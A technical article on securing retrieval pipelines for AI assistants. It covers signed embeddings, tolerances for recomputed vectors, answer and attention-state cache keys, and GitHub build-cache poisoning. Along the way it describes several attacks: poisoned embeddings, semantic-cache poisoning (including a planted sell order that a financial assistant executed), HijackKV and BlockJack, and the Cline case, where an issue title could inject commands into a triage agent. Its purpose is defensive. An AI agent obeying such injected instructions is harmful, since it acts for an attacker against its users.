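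The verifier always checks the signature, but it compares the text, vector or model only if the calling program supplies them. Wanger suggests a signature-only check during searches and a full check during audits. A signature-only check will accept a genuine pin beside an altered vector, so a team that relies on it could use altered vectors until the next audit. As with other signed data, the calling program must also reject vectors that have no pin.

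#### What VectorPin cannot catch

Wanger lists four cases that pass verification:

- The attacker has stolen the signing key.
- The attacker controls the embedding step and gets a malicious vector signed.
- Someone changed the text before the pipeline embedded it.
- Someone copied a whole record, with its text, vector and pin, to another place.

The last case is possible because version 1 does not require a pin to include the ID of its record or collection. A program can put those IDs in the `extra` field, but the verifier must then check them. Last month's text, vector and pin would still pass verification if they were restored together under the same ID, so VectorPin also needs the sequence numbers or signed snapshots that protect other releases from rollback.

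ThirdKey, Wanger's company, now documents version 2 of the protocol, which is incompatible with version 1 unless the user turns on a special verifier for old pins. According to *Module verifier*, the new verifier accepts optional IDs that guard against replay, and each key can have a validity period. The documentation still specifies Ed25519, which is a reason to hesitate after the NSA's December advisory.

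When the company publishes an index as a complete release, it can detect any later change by signing a manifest that covers the chunks and embeddings, which takes one signature instead of thousands. VectorPin is more useful for a database where programs add and replace individual records all day.

### When the signer is the attacker

An intruder who controls the embedding job, or a dishonest employee who runs it, can sign any vectors they like. Li and colleagues planted vectors near the centres of clusters of genuine ones, where they were close to many questions at once. When the planted vectors made up about 1% of a collection, they appeared in roughly 80% of top-ten results, and the attacker did not need to know what users would ask. The attack could also reach a company through a public dataset that comes with ready-made embeddings.

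A verifier can check stored vectors by recomputing them from their text. Checking a random sample may reveal a large attack. If 1% of the vectors are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But an attacker targeting one question may need to alter only one vector, which a sample would probably miss, so the verifier has to recompute them all to catch this.

Recomputed vectors rarely match the originals exactly, so a verifier might accept any stored vector within a small angle of the one it recomputes. *Signed but Steerable*, by the researchers who tested signed knowledge packs on a Raspberry Pi, measures what an attacker can do within that angle. The attacker in the study can choose the vectors, but all the text has to pass review.

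#### The margin law

Take a question for which the right chunk ranks first. Let θ_g be the angle between the question and the right chunk, and θ_c the angle between the question and the nearest other chunk. The margin is the difference:

m = θ_c − θ_g

The verifier accepts a stored vector if its cosine similarity to the recomputed vector is at least τ. This allows an angle of up to α between the two vectors, where cos α = τ.

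1. The attacker turns the competing chunk's vector straight towards the question by α. Its angle from the question falls to θ_c − α, or to zero if α is larger than θ_c.
2. No other permitted change brings it closer. The angle from the question to the honest vector cannot exceed the angle from the question to the altered vector plus the angle from there to the honest one, so the altered vector is always at least θ_c − α from the question.
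3. The competing chunk takes first place if θ_c − α < θ_g, which is the same as m < α.

The share of questions open to attack is therefore the share with margins below the tolerated angle:

exposed share = (number of questions with m < arccos τ) / (number of questions)

In the refund example, the right chunk is at 40° and its competitor at 43°, so the margin is 3°.

| Cosine tolerance | Permitted angle | Competitor after the attack | Ranked first |
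|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 40.44° | Refund chunk |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 34.89° | Exchange chunk |

Even the stricter check fails if the attacker can alter both vectors. Turning the refund chunk's vector away by 2.56° puts it at 42.56°, behind the exchange chunk at 40.44°. By altering two vectors, the attacker can overcome any margin below 2α. The results below assume only one altered vector, so they understate what an attacker with free access to the index could do.

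A tolerance of 0.999 is looser than it sounds because the cosine changes very slowly near zero degrees. For a small angle α in radians, cos α is about 1 − α²/2, so tightening the tolerance tenfold, to 0.9999, reduces the allowed angle only about threefold, to 0.81°.

### How many questions are exposed

*Signed but Steerable* used two embedding models to measure the margins of over 3,000 questions about the 950 Wikipedia passages from the earlier pack study. The median margin was 5.2° for BGE-M3 and 7.4° for the smaller MiniLM. The table separates attackers who know the question's exact wording from those who know only other questions about the same passage. The first figure in each pair is for BGE-M3, the second for MiniLM.

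| Cosine tolerance | Angle | Attacker knows the exact wording | Attacker knows only related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999976 | 0.04° | 0.49% / 0.24% | 0.05% / 0.03% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% / 16.8% | 4.5% / 2.3% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% / 54.7% | 21.7% / 10.2% |
| 0.95 | 18.19° | 99.6% / 91.9% | 62.2% / 30.8% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% / 98.4% | 81.2% / 44.0% |

The top row shows the largest difference the researchers saw between two types of processor running the same 32-bit model. The bottom row allows for a verifier that runs MiniLM with 8-bit integers, a common way to save time on small devices. The researchers chose 0.904 because it accepts 99.9% of genuine vectors. A team could easily end up with a similar threshold by loosening the check until the false alarms stopped, but the check would then offer almost no protection.

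The percentages cover only questions the search originally got right, which were 78% of the answerable ones with BGE-M3 and 70% with MiniLM. They also count each question separately, so 25% does not mean one altered index could redirect a quarter of all questions at once.

Across five collections, the tolerance in the top row left up to 5.5% of questions open to attack. For many of these the exposure was harmless, because there were two identical copies of the right document and replacing one with the other changes nothing. Without exact duplicates, the highest figure was 1.2%.

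A company can calculate its exposure from trusted vectors and a log of past questions, without running an attack. It should recalculate when it changes its embedding model or adds many similar documents, since either can shrink the margins.

#### Compressed vectors

Many vector databases compress vectors to save memory, and each form of compression changes their direction. An audit that compares a recomputed vector with a compressed one must allow for that change, or it would reject valid data.

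- Scalar quantisation rounds each number to one of a fixed set of levels, 256 for the 8-bit version and 16 for the 4-bit version.
- Product quantisation cuts the vector into short pieces. For each piece, it stores the number of the closest entry in a shared codebook.
- Binary quantisation keeps only the sign of each number.

The study set each tolerance at the largest change that compression caused in honest vectors. The ranges cover five collections and two models.

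| Storage format | Bits per dimension | Tolerance needed | Questions exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 16 | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| 8-bit scalar | 8 | 0.35–0.56° | 2.0–14.5% |
| 4-bit scalar | 4 | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 1 | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| Binary | 1 | 41–47° | 100% |

The researchers then attacked a product-quantised FAISS index of 57,638 documents. For each of 60 questions, they took an irrelevant document that had ranked between 11th and 60th and altered its stored codes as far as the audit's tolerance of about 38° allowed. All 60 altered vectors passed the audit, and the irrelevant document reached first place for 25% of the questions.

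The attack's 25% success rate is well below the 100% exposure that the margin law gives for this index. The law assumes that the attacker promotes the nearest competitor and can choose any direction, but this attack started with lower-ranked documents and could use only codebook entries. A better search for codes might have succeeded more often, so 25% is a lower limit.

#### The effect on answers

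The last attack used the Raspberry Pi assistant and 100 questions that its documents could answer. The researchers added a chunk with an editorial note that the requested information was not in the collection. The vector computed from the chunk's text would not have brought it into the prompt, so for each question they gave it a false vector within the verifier's tolerance.

| Verifier | Note among the top three chunks | Correct answers | Refusals |
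|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Tolerance 0.999 | 2% | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Tolerance 0.904 | 94% | 0.39 | 0.50 |

The stricter tolerance worked well here, even though the margin law leaves 17% to 25% of questions exposed at 0.999, because promoting an unrelated note is much harder than promoting the runner-up. The experiment assumes that a reviewer would approve the note, but a sentence claiming that the information is missing might well look odd in a handbook. A better-disguised attack could promote a genuine chunk that applies to a different product or country.

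### Why recomputed vectors differ

Computers store most decimal numbers approximately and round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 0.4 to 100 first, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

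A verifier can't simply recompute a vector and compare digests, because the same model can produce slightly different numbers from the same text. The order in which the model adds numbers affects rounding, and that order depends on the processor, the number of threads and the batch size. In the study's tests with 32-bit numbers, the largest difference in any one number was between about 0.0000001 and 0.00001, depending on the model and machines. That is far too small to affect most searches but enough to change the vector's digest.

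Some 8-bit methods vary much more because they choose their rounding scale from the texts in the current batch, so the same sentence can get a different vector when it is batched with other sentences. In these tests, individual numbers in the vectors changed by up to 0.03. Exact comparison is possible only if both sides run a computation that always gives the same bits, such as one that uses only integers with fixed scales. None of the ordinary setups in the study reliably gave the same bits across batch sizes and processors.

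### Comparing codes

*Signed but Steerable* proposes a better check for compressed indexes. The verifier recomputes each embedding from its text, compresses it as the database does, and compares the resulting codes with the stored ones. Each code covers a range of values, so tiny rounding differences usually leave it unchanged.

Small numerical differences between machines matter only near a boundary between two codes. Suppose the database rounds every number to the nearest hundredth. The publisher's machine computes 0.1250001 and stores 0.13, but the verifier computes 0.1249999 and gets 0.12. To avoid a false alarm, the verifier uses a guard band, which might extend 0.0000003 on either side of 0.125. Its value lies inside the band, so it accepts either code. If it had computed 0.1230000, it would accept only 0.12.

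A dishonest publisher could still choose whichever code suits it better in each borderline case. The verifier prevents this by replacing every accepted code with its own, a step the paper calls canonicalisation, so the publisher's numbers don't affect the search. Even without this step, suitable guard bands left at most 0.16% of questions exposed.

The tests covered three pairs of processors: an NVIDIA GPU and a desktop processor, the GPU and processor of an Apple M2 laptop, and the desktop and the Raspberry Pi. With 8-bit scalar codes and no guard band, about 99% of honest MiniLM vectors matched exactly, but only 91% of BGE-M3 vectors did. A guard band of 0.000003 was enough to accept all of them. Product-quantised codes matched in at least 99.99% of cases without a guard band, because their ranges are wide. The formats for which a tolerance is useless are therefore the easiest to verify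 by comparing codes. The method also caught all 60 altered vectors from the FAISS attack.

The verifier compares the stored codes with its own so that the company can reject a mismatched release and investigate. Overwriting everything with the verifier's codes would make searches just as safe, but nobody would learn of any tampering.

For an uncompressed index, the simplest approach is to discard the supplied vectors and search with recomputed ones. The company should do this on a machine that the people and programs running the original embedding job can't control.

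#### What it costs

Almost all the time this check takes is spent recomputing the embeddings. On the Apple laptop, recomputing MiniLM embeddings for the 57,638 documents took 277 seconds on the processor and 106 seconds on the GPU. The embeddings file in the example manifest has room for 8,000 vectors of 384 numbers, MiniLM's size. At the same rate, the laptop's processor could recompute them in about 40 seconds, which is fast enough to do for every release. BGE-M3 is much slower and took 966 seconds for 5,000 documents.

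On the Raspberry Pi, MiniLM took 72.9 seconds to embed the whole collection with 32-bit numbers and 41.6 seconds with 8-bit integers. Embedding competes with the language model for the processor, so checking eight chunks per second slowed the model's output by 23% to 31%, and embedding at full speed slowed it by 64% to 74%. Such a device should check a new pack before answering from it, or while nobody is using the device.

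#### What remains untested

The study's FAISS indexes were flat, so a search compares the question with every vector. Larger databases often group vectors into clusters or link them in a graph so that a search can skip most of them. A verifier could recompute each vector's cluster in the same way as its codes. The links in a graph are harder to check because they don't depend on the text alone, and an attacker who removed the links to a chunk could hide it without changing its vector. Until someone develops a check for this, rebuilding the graph from verified vectors is safer than accepting one from the publisher.

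The codebook has to come from a trusted source because it determines what each code means. The audit doesn't cover later changes to the index, so the company still has to sign the verified index or restrict who can write to it. The researchers tested two embedding models on English text and did not test specialised AI chips. Their guard bands suit the machines they used, so other teams would need to measure their own.

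The paper also does not cover attackers who change both the text and the vectors. Recomputing vectors from the stored text can't catch this if the attacker computed the new vectors from the false text, because the two will match. The paper tested two automatic ways to screen new text. A small language model meant to detect contradictions did worse than guessing, because it tended to treat a near-copy with one changed fact as consistent with the original. A test for near-duplicates worked much better, but it could miss a full paraphrase.

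Rules about who may make which changes were more dependable. In the paper's update tests, adding a chunk required only one signature, but replacing or deleting one required signatures from several editors. Combined with checks on digests, sequence numbers, revoked keys and a public log, these requirements blocked all 12 attacks that broke the update rules. A single signer could still add a false chunk beside the true one, so additions need review too.

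## Securing caches of model answers and attention states

Even if every chunk and embedding in an index passes verification, a customer can still get an outdated answer from a cache. The assistant in the handbook example can reuse earlier work at two points. The first is an answer cache, which stores finished replies and returns one when a customer asks the same or a similar question, so the language model doesn't have to run again.

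A KV cache stores intermediate results of reading the prompt. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, it computes two vectors for every token, called a key and a value, and later tokens use them to take the earlier text into account. These vectors are the model's attention states. If a thousand prompts begin with the same instructions, the server can compute the attention states for those instructions once. (The "key" in "KV cache" has nothing to do with a cache key.)

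A person can read a stored answer and notice that it is wrong, but can't check attention states this way because they are long lists of numbers. Their safety therefore depends on how the server stores them and decides when to reuse them.

### What a cache key must cover

The cache key for an answer has to include everything that could change the answer. Suppose the company also runs the assistant for a partner shop that accepts returns for only 14 days. The shop is a second tenant, a customer or group whose data the system has to keep separate.

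| Left out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Exact input, including earlier messages | A customer discussing refunds asks "How long do I have?" and gets the answer stored for a question about warranties |
| Model and adapter version | The company replaces a model that misread price tables, but customers still get its wrong prices |
| System prompt | The company tells the assistant to stop offering free return postage, but stored answers still offer it |
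| Version of the retrieved data | Release 42 cuts the refund period to 30 days, but the stored answer says 60 |
| Tenant | The partner shop's customers read that they have 30 days instead of 14 |
| Expiry time | A week after a sale ends, the assistant still says it ends in three days |

The cache key should identify the adapter, a small set of extra parameters that specialises a model, and the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. It should also cover settings that affect the answer, such as its maximum length. The cache stores an expiry time with the answer rather than in the key, and the program checks that time before using the answer.

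The company could compute the key like this:

key = SHA-256( tenant ‖ model digest ‖ adapter digest ‖ system prompt digest ‖ data release ‖ settings ‖ full input )

The program has to mark where each field ends, for example by writing the field's length before it. Otherwise, release 4 with a maximum answer length of 2500 and release 42 with a maximum of 500 could both be written as 42500. The release number should come from the signed manifest rather than a "latest" label, because an attacker who can move the label could make old answers match again.

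Including the release number in the key makes every stored answer unusable after each release, even if only one page changed. The company can avoid this by searching the index first and using the digests of the retrieved chunks in the key instead. An answer then stays usable as long as the search returns the same text. The search has to run for every question, but it usually takes much less computation than running the language model.

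A good key only ensures that the program looks up the right entry. Someone who can write to the cache can still put a false answer under a correct key, so the company has to restrict write access or authenticate the entries.

### How vLLM identifies attention states

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, reuses attention states when a new prompt begins with the same tokens as an earlier one. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, it splits the prompt into blocks and hashes each full block together with the previous block's hash:

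hash(n) = H( hash(n − 1), tokens in block n, extra values )

Each hash therefore depends on the whole prompt up to that point. The system prompt, retrieved text and earlier messages are part of the prompt, so they need no separate fields. If the handbook text changes, the hashes change from the first changed block onwards, and vLLM computes new states.

The extra values include the adapter's ID, a hash of any image and an optional value called a salt. The image hash is needed because vLLM puts the same placeholder tokens in the prompt for every image. Without the hash, a question about one customer's photo could reuse the attention states from another customer's photo.

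The documentation does not list the base model's version among these values. Omitting it is safe for an in-memory cache on a server that runs one model, but a cache that is shared between servers or survives a restart also needs the model's digest. The adapter ID is only a name, so a company that changes an adapter should give it a new ID.

vLLM can separate tenants by adding a salt to the first block's hash, so that only requests with the same salt can share cached attention states. The company's own server should set the salt, because a customer who could choose it might be able to share another tenant's states.

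Separation also protects privacy. A request finishes sooner when it can reuse stored states, so an outsider can time requests to test whether someone else has sent a particular text. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) used such timing differences to infer confidential system prompts and other users' prompts.

Correct attention states don't go stale while the model stays the same, so vLLM discards blocks only when it needs space, starting with the least recently used. This becomes a problem if a block is damaged. In the forum thread *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, a user described endlessly repetitive output that stopped after a slight change to the system prompt. The user only suspected the cache, but according to the reply, vLLM would keep reusing a bad block and had no setting to make blocks expire. Restarting the server clears a cache held in memory.

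### CVE-2025-25183

A key that covers the right fields can still fail if the hash function is weak. vLLM originally used Python's built-in `hash()`, which is meant for fast lookups and does not resist deliberate collisions. The first block has no previous block, so vLLM hashed `None`, Python's empty value, in its place. Python 3.12 made the hash of `None` a predictable constant, so an attacker could work out vLLM's block hashes on another machine.

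According to GitHub's *vLLM uses Python 3.12 built-in hash() which leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025), an attacker who knew a prompt in use could fill the cache using a different prompt with the same hash. A later request with the original prompt would reuse attention states computed from the attacker's text.

The advisory estimates that a cache of 50,000 messages with an average length of 300 would produce an accidental collision about once in a trillion requests. This estimate is consistent with a 64-bit hash and blocks of 16 tokens. The cache would hold about 940,000 blocks, and each request would look up about 19, which gives nearly 18 million chances of a match per request. Dividing the 2⁶⁴ possible hashes by 18 million gives about a trillion requests per collision.

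This estimate assumes random hashes, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who searches for a collision. The attacker can try candidates offline and send only the one that works. GitHub still rated the vulnerability low severity, partly because the attack is complex.

vLLM 0.7.2 fixed the problem by starting the hash calculation from a value that changes each time vLLM runs. This made collisions hard to predict but kept the same hash function. vLLM added SHA-256 as an option in version 0.8.3 and made it the default in version 0.11. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail* lists no workaround for versions before 0.7.2.

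SHA-256 adds very little delay. In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, the developer who proposed the change measured 3.64 ms for 50,000 tokens on an Apple M2, compared with 0.83 ms for `hash()`. An earlier edition of vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* put the extra time at about 6 ms for the same number of tokens. vLLM still offers xxHash, a faster non-cryptographic hash, with a warning that collisions could leak private information between tenants. A team that has upgraded should check that an old configuration file doesn't select xxHash.

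### Matching similar questions

Customers rarely word a question the same way, so a cache that requires an exact match finds few stored answers. A semantic cache finds more by using the question's embedding as its key. It returns a stored answer if the cosine similarity between the new question's embedding and the stored one is at least some threshold τ.

This can go wrong without an attacker. "How long do I have to return a coat?" and "How long do I have to return a sale coat?" have similar embeddings but may have different answers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, give a lower limit for such errors:

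share of matches that are wrong ≥ 1 − (share of questions the answer suits) / (share of questions that match)

Suppose a stored answer is correct for 2% of incoming questions, but the cache's similarity threshold lets it match 2.5%. Then at least 1 − 2/2.5 = 20% of its matches are wrong. Raising the threshold reduces these errors, but the cache also answers fewer questions.

The same looseness lets an attacker create collisions. An embedding model has to give similar questions similar vectors, so an attacker can make small changes to a text that gradually move its vector towards a chosen target. This gradual approach fails against SHA-256, because changing one letter gives an unrelated digest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a semantic key can't have both the tolerance that makes it useful and the collision resistance of a cryptographic hash.

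#### CacheAttack

An attack called CacheAttack needs only an ordinary account on a service whose users share a cache. The attacker writes a malicious request and adds words that bring its embedding close to that of a question another user is likely to ask. The cache stores the model's answer. When the other user asks that question, the cache returns the answer to the malicious request. The attacker never edits a cache entry, and the cache works as designed.

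The researchers tested this with GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, and the language model Qwen3-8B. They targeted 50 questions from a public collection and drew the malicious requests from a set of 4,185. The victim's question matched the planted entry in 86.9% of cases, and the answer showed the injected behaviour in 81.1%. A cache that stores attention states under similarity keys was about as vulnerable, with rates of 85.8% and 83.0%. The questions matched planted entries in 80.6% of cases on Amazon's semantic caching service and 88.3% on Microsoft's.

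The attacker doesn't need to know which embedding model the cache uses. When the researchers prepared requests with one model and tried them on a cache that used another, between 50% and 87% still matched. But they planted the malicious entry first and then sent the exact question it targeted. A busy cache may already contain a genuine answer to a common question, and that entry may match better, so the attack would probably succeed less often.

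The harm is greater when the assistant can take actions. In a demonstration with a financial assistant, the attacker planted a cached response containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user asked about market news, the assistant retrieved that response and placed the order from the user's account.

Zhang and colleagues added a secret salt to each question before computing its embedding, but this reduced the match rate by only 8 to 21 percentage points. A secret salt makes a SHA-256 hash unpredictable to an attacker, whereas an embedding still mostly reflects the rest of the text. Giving each user a separate cache stops attacks on other users completely, but fewer questions then match a stored answer.

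#### LaCache

*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the answer as well as the question. When a new question matches a stored one, a small language model writes the first 20 tokens of a fresh answer. The cache compares their embedding with that of the stored answer's first 20 tokens, and returns the stored answer only if the two are similar enough. An attacker can choose almost any wording for the planted question, but will find it harder to make a malicious answer begin like the genuine one.

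The main tests used a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters and 500 attempts per attack. The table shows how often the victim's question retrieved a planted answer, among attempts where the model had produced the malicious answer.

| Defence | CacheAttack | Victim's question with an added instruction | Victim's question with false background |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 95% | 97% |
| Filter for unnatural wording | 65% | 93% | 97% |
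| Language model judges the question | 1% | 44% | 87% |
| LaCache | 0% | 1% | 14% |

LaCache still reused answers for 93% of harmless rephrased questions, compared with 100% for the undefended cache. Its check took 68.6 ms per question, or 50.0 ms with a smaller drafting model. Liang and colleagues estimate that LaCache keeps 73% to 97% of the computing savings of an ordinary semantic cache, depending on how often questions match and how long the answers are.

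The check can miss a small change that matters. Two of the paper's examples of false answers are that Sydney is Australia's capital and that water boils at 80 °C at sea level. Their similarity to the true answers was 0.824 and 0.827, well above the 0.70 threshold LaCache uses with those models, so both would pass. A stored answer that gives the refund period as 60 days instead of 30 would probably pass too. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee doesn't cover subtle misinformation, which it describes as of limited value to attackers. This gap is serious for a support assistant, whose answers often depend on a single number. It also means that LaCache can't replace the data version in the key.

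An attacker can also ask the model to answer correctly and then add something false, which succeeded in 17% of attempts. In most of these cases, the false statement followed a complete genuine answer and often contradicted it. That might make a reader suspicious, but a malicious link at the end wouldn't need to contradict the answer.

### Altered and misdirected attention states

An exact key doesn't help if the states stored under it are wrong, or if the server reads a different block from the one it looked up. Three attacks cause these failures in different ways, and no single defence stops all three.

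| Attack | Authenticated digest of the states | Separate tenants | Check on the block mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| History Swapping | Stops it if the server checks just before use | No protection against someone who can write to the storage | No protection |
| HijackKV | No protection | Stops attacks from other tenants | No protection |
| BlockJack | No protection if the digest only shows that a block is unaltered | Stops it if each tenant has its own server process | Stops it |

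#### History Swapping

An attacker who can read and overwrite attention states, in storage or in transit between pieces of hardware, can sometimes change the topic of a model's answer. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025) waited until a model was partway through an answer about espresso, then replaced part of its states with states from a text about the life cycle of stars. They tried 324 combinations of settings on four Qwen3 models. In 64 of them, about 20%, the answer moved to the new topic, sometimes only after hundreds more tokens. Other attempts produced repetitive or incoherent text.

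All 64 successes came from runs that overwrote the states in every layer of the model. The settings in the paper imply 108 such runs, a success rate of about 59%. This is the more relevant figure because an attacker who can write to one layer's states can usually write to them all. The experiment used only one pair of topics, so it doesn't show how precisely an attacker could control an answer.

As with files, a plain digest stored beside the states wouldn't help. The server can instead use an HMAC with a secret that the storage accounts can't read:

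tag = HMAC( secret, cache key ‖ attention states )

Including the cache key in the HMAC input prevents an attacker from moving genuine states to another prompt's entry. An HMAC suits this job better than a signature because the same server, or group of servers, writes and reads the states.

Checking the tag takes time because attention states are large. For Llama-3.1-8B, they take up 128 KiB per token at 16-bit precision, so a 3,000-token prompt needs 375 MiB. At the speed of Dhekne's library, hashing them would take 1.2 seconds, and a fast GPU could probably recompute them sooner. A team should time both hashing and recomputing before storing states outside the server. States kept in memory that only the server can write to don't need this check.

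#### HijackKV

HijackKV needs only ordinary requests, but the server has to share states between users and reuse them wherever the same passage appears. vLLM's prefix cache, however, reuses a passage's states only if everything before the passage is also identical, in which case the model would have computed the same states anyway, apart from tiny rounding differences.

Some newer systems compare only the passage, so they can reuse a handbook chunk's states wherever the chunk appears in a prompt. But those states also depend on the text that preceded the chunk when they were computed. An attacker can send carefully chosen text followed by a genuine handbook chunk, and the server stores chunk states influenced by the attacker's text. If a customer's prompt contains the same chunk, the server reuses those states, even though the prompt doesn't contain the attacker's text.

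*HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models of about 8 billion parameters, using 200 questions from each of four sets. The attacker prepared the text using a copy of the target model. Averaged over all models, question sets and methods of reuse, the attack changed 94% of the answers and produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. The attacker had much less control without a copy of the target model. Text prepared on Llama-3.1-8B changed about 75% of the answers on Llama-3.3-70B, but produced the chosen answer only about 37% of the time.

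The attacker's states also have to enter the cache before the genuine ones. The most popular chunks are probably cached already, so the researchers consider moderately popular text the most practical target.

A digest can't detect this attack, because nobody alters the states after the server computes them. Systems that reuse passages this way often recompute 10% to 20% of the reused states to improve accuracy, but this gives little protection. Even when the server recomputed half of them, the attacker got the chosen answer 39% of the time on average. Recomputing 80% reduced this to about 12%, with roughly three and a half to four times the overhead of recomputing 20%.

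Reusing stored states only when the whole preceding text matches prevents the attack completely. If that makes the cache too slow, a trusted job could compute the states for every handbook chunk in advance, with no customer's text before it, and the server could store only those states. This removes the attacker's influence but not the loss of accuracy. With no attack and no recomputation, reusing states this way lowered one model's accuracy from 73% to 58% on one of the question sets.

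#### BlockJack

vLLM keeps a block table that records where in memory the server has put each part of a request's attention states. Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026), in *BlockJack*, changed one number in this table, so that one user's request read another user's block. The stored states, the prompts and the model all stayed the same.

The attacker must run a program on the same physical machine as the server, and the machine's memory must be vulnerable to Rowhammer, a technique that changes bits by repeatedly accessing nearby rows of memory. If the change affects the attacker's own request, the answer can reveal the victim's text. This worked on all seven models tested. If the change affects the victim's request, the model answers using the attacker's text.

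To measure the second kind of harm, the researchers changed the table in software and used 248 scenarios based on real patients' messages. For example, a victim might describe crushing chest pain, while the attacker described mild pain after a meal. Between 5.2% and 41.1% of the answers recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit the patient's question, depending on the model tested and on which of five language models judged the results.

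The tests with real memory faults were more limited. On a computer with DDR4 memory known to be vulnerable, 11 of 20 attempts, each lasting up to 90 minutes, produced the intended effect. The researchers used a kernel module, which requires administrator rights, to put the table in a vulnerable part of memory, and they paused vLLM while causing the faults. A real attacker would have to succeed without either. Many vLLM servers also keep the table in GPU memory, where the researchers did not attempt a physical attack.

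Salts don't stop BlockJack, because they affect only which stored states vLLM finds, and the fault happens after that. The redirected block would also pass a digest check, since its contents are unaltered. An effective check keeps a separate record of which blocks belong to each request and compares the table with that record before every use. vLLM's developers confirmed the vulnerability in September 2026 and proposed a patch that does this. Wang and colleagues found that the patch rejected the corrupted entries they tested, with some loss of speed.

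Giving each tenant a separate server process with its own block table and memory pool also prevents one tenant's request from reading another's states. This setup costs more to run because the processes can't share states or batch different tenants' requests. Separate processes are probably worthwhile for medical or financial services that run on shared machines. A company that controls every program on its machines has less reason to do this.

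### What to share

The table assumes that attackers can send requests but can't write to the cache.

| Stored item | Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention states for a system prompt that isn't secret | Share | Exact-prefix keys with SHA-256 |
| Attention states for customers' messages or private documents | Keep per tenant | A salt set by the company's server, or separate server processes for sensitive data |
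| Attention states reused wherever a passage appears | Share only if a trusted job computed them | No states from customers' requests |
| Answers that staff wrote or reviewed | Share among tenants with the same policy | Data version in the key, and an expiry time |
| Other answers from public text, matched exactly | Share if it doesn't matter who learns that someone asked | All the fields in the key |
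| Answers matched by similarity | Keep per tenant, or per user if users don't trust one another | A high threshold, and a LaCache-style check if the extra delay is acceptable |
| Answers that contain account details | Do not cache | – |
| Responses that place orders, send messages or run other tools | Do not cache | – |
| Answers about stock levels or delivery status | Do not cache | – |

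## Securing build caches shared between trusted and untrusted jobs

The programs that run a pipeline often come from a cache too. When a developer changes the code, an automated build service starts a clean machine, installs the libraries the code needs, runs the tests and may publish a new release. Downloading hundreds of libraries for every job is slow, so the service saves them after one job and restores them in the next. Someone who can plant an entry in this cache can run code inside later jobs, including the one that publishes releases. They could then publish a version of the program with the checks on stored data removed.

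### How a release job restores an outsider's files

The incidents below all involved GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. Projects choose their own cache keys, and many use a pattern like this one:

key = operating system ‖ "-pnpm-store-" ‖ hash of the lock file

pnpm installs JavaScript libraries, and its lock file lists the exact version of each one. If the lock file hasn't changed since the last job, the cache key is the same and the job restores the saved libraries.

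The key describes the libraries the job expects, but nothing checks the restored files against that description. Python's hash-based bytecode files have the same weakness. In a public project, anyone can read the lock file and work out the key. A cache entry doesn't always have to match the key exactly, either. According to GitHub's documentation, the cache searches for the exact key first, then for keys that begin with it, and then for other prefixes listed in the workflow. If it finds nothing in the job's own branch, it repeats the search in the default branch.

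GitHub separates caches by branch, which is supposed to keep outsiders' entries away from releases. An outsider proposes a change by editing a copy of the repository (a fork) and opening a pull request. If the project tests the change with the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, any cache entry the job saves is available only to that pull request. But some triggers run the job in the context of the default branch. These include `pull_request_target`, which lets a workflow label or comment on outsiders' pull requests, and the opening of an issue (a bug report or question). Until June 2026, these jobs saved their entries in the default branch's cache, which release jobs read from.

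Restricting a job to read-only access to the repository did not stop it from writing to the cache. In a proposal to fix the problem, GitHub explained that every job automatically received a separate credential for the cache, whatever its permissions.

GitHub doesn't allow a job to overwrite an existing cache entry, but an intruder can get around this by filling the cache until GitHub deletes the genuine entry. By default a repository can store 10 GB of cache entries, and GitHub deletes old ones to stay under the limit. GitHub's *New date for enforcement of cache eviction policy* (2025) describes a daily clean-up that was about to become hourly. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reports in *Clinejection* that since 20 November 2025 GitHub has deleted entries as soon as a repository exceeds the limit. An intruder can therefore replace an entry within a single job.

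According to Houwing's *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (2026), Khan showed in 2024 that a job with no secrets and read-only permissions could poison the cache used by a release. That December, attackers used this technique against Ultralytics, which makes a popular computer vision library, and published four releases containing a cryptocurrency miner. The project's own release workflow built the first two after restoring the poisoned cache, and the attackers uploaded the other two with an unrevoked token.

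### Cline, December 2025 to February 2026

Cline is an AI coding tool for code editors. Its maintainers added a GitHub workflow in which an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, sorted incoming issues. The workflow put each issue's title into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore attempt a prompt injection attack by opening an issue whose title told the agent to run their code. This workflow had few permissions, but it shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which held the tokens for publishing Cline.

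The timeline combines Cline's *Post-mortem* with Khan's account. Times are in US Pacific Time.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the vulnerability privately and gets no answer |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the vulnerability. Within 30 minutes Cline removes the workflow and starts replacing its tokens, but it deletes the wrong npm token |
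| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they have working Cline credentials |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. | Someone uses the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version and soon revokes the token |

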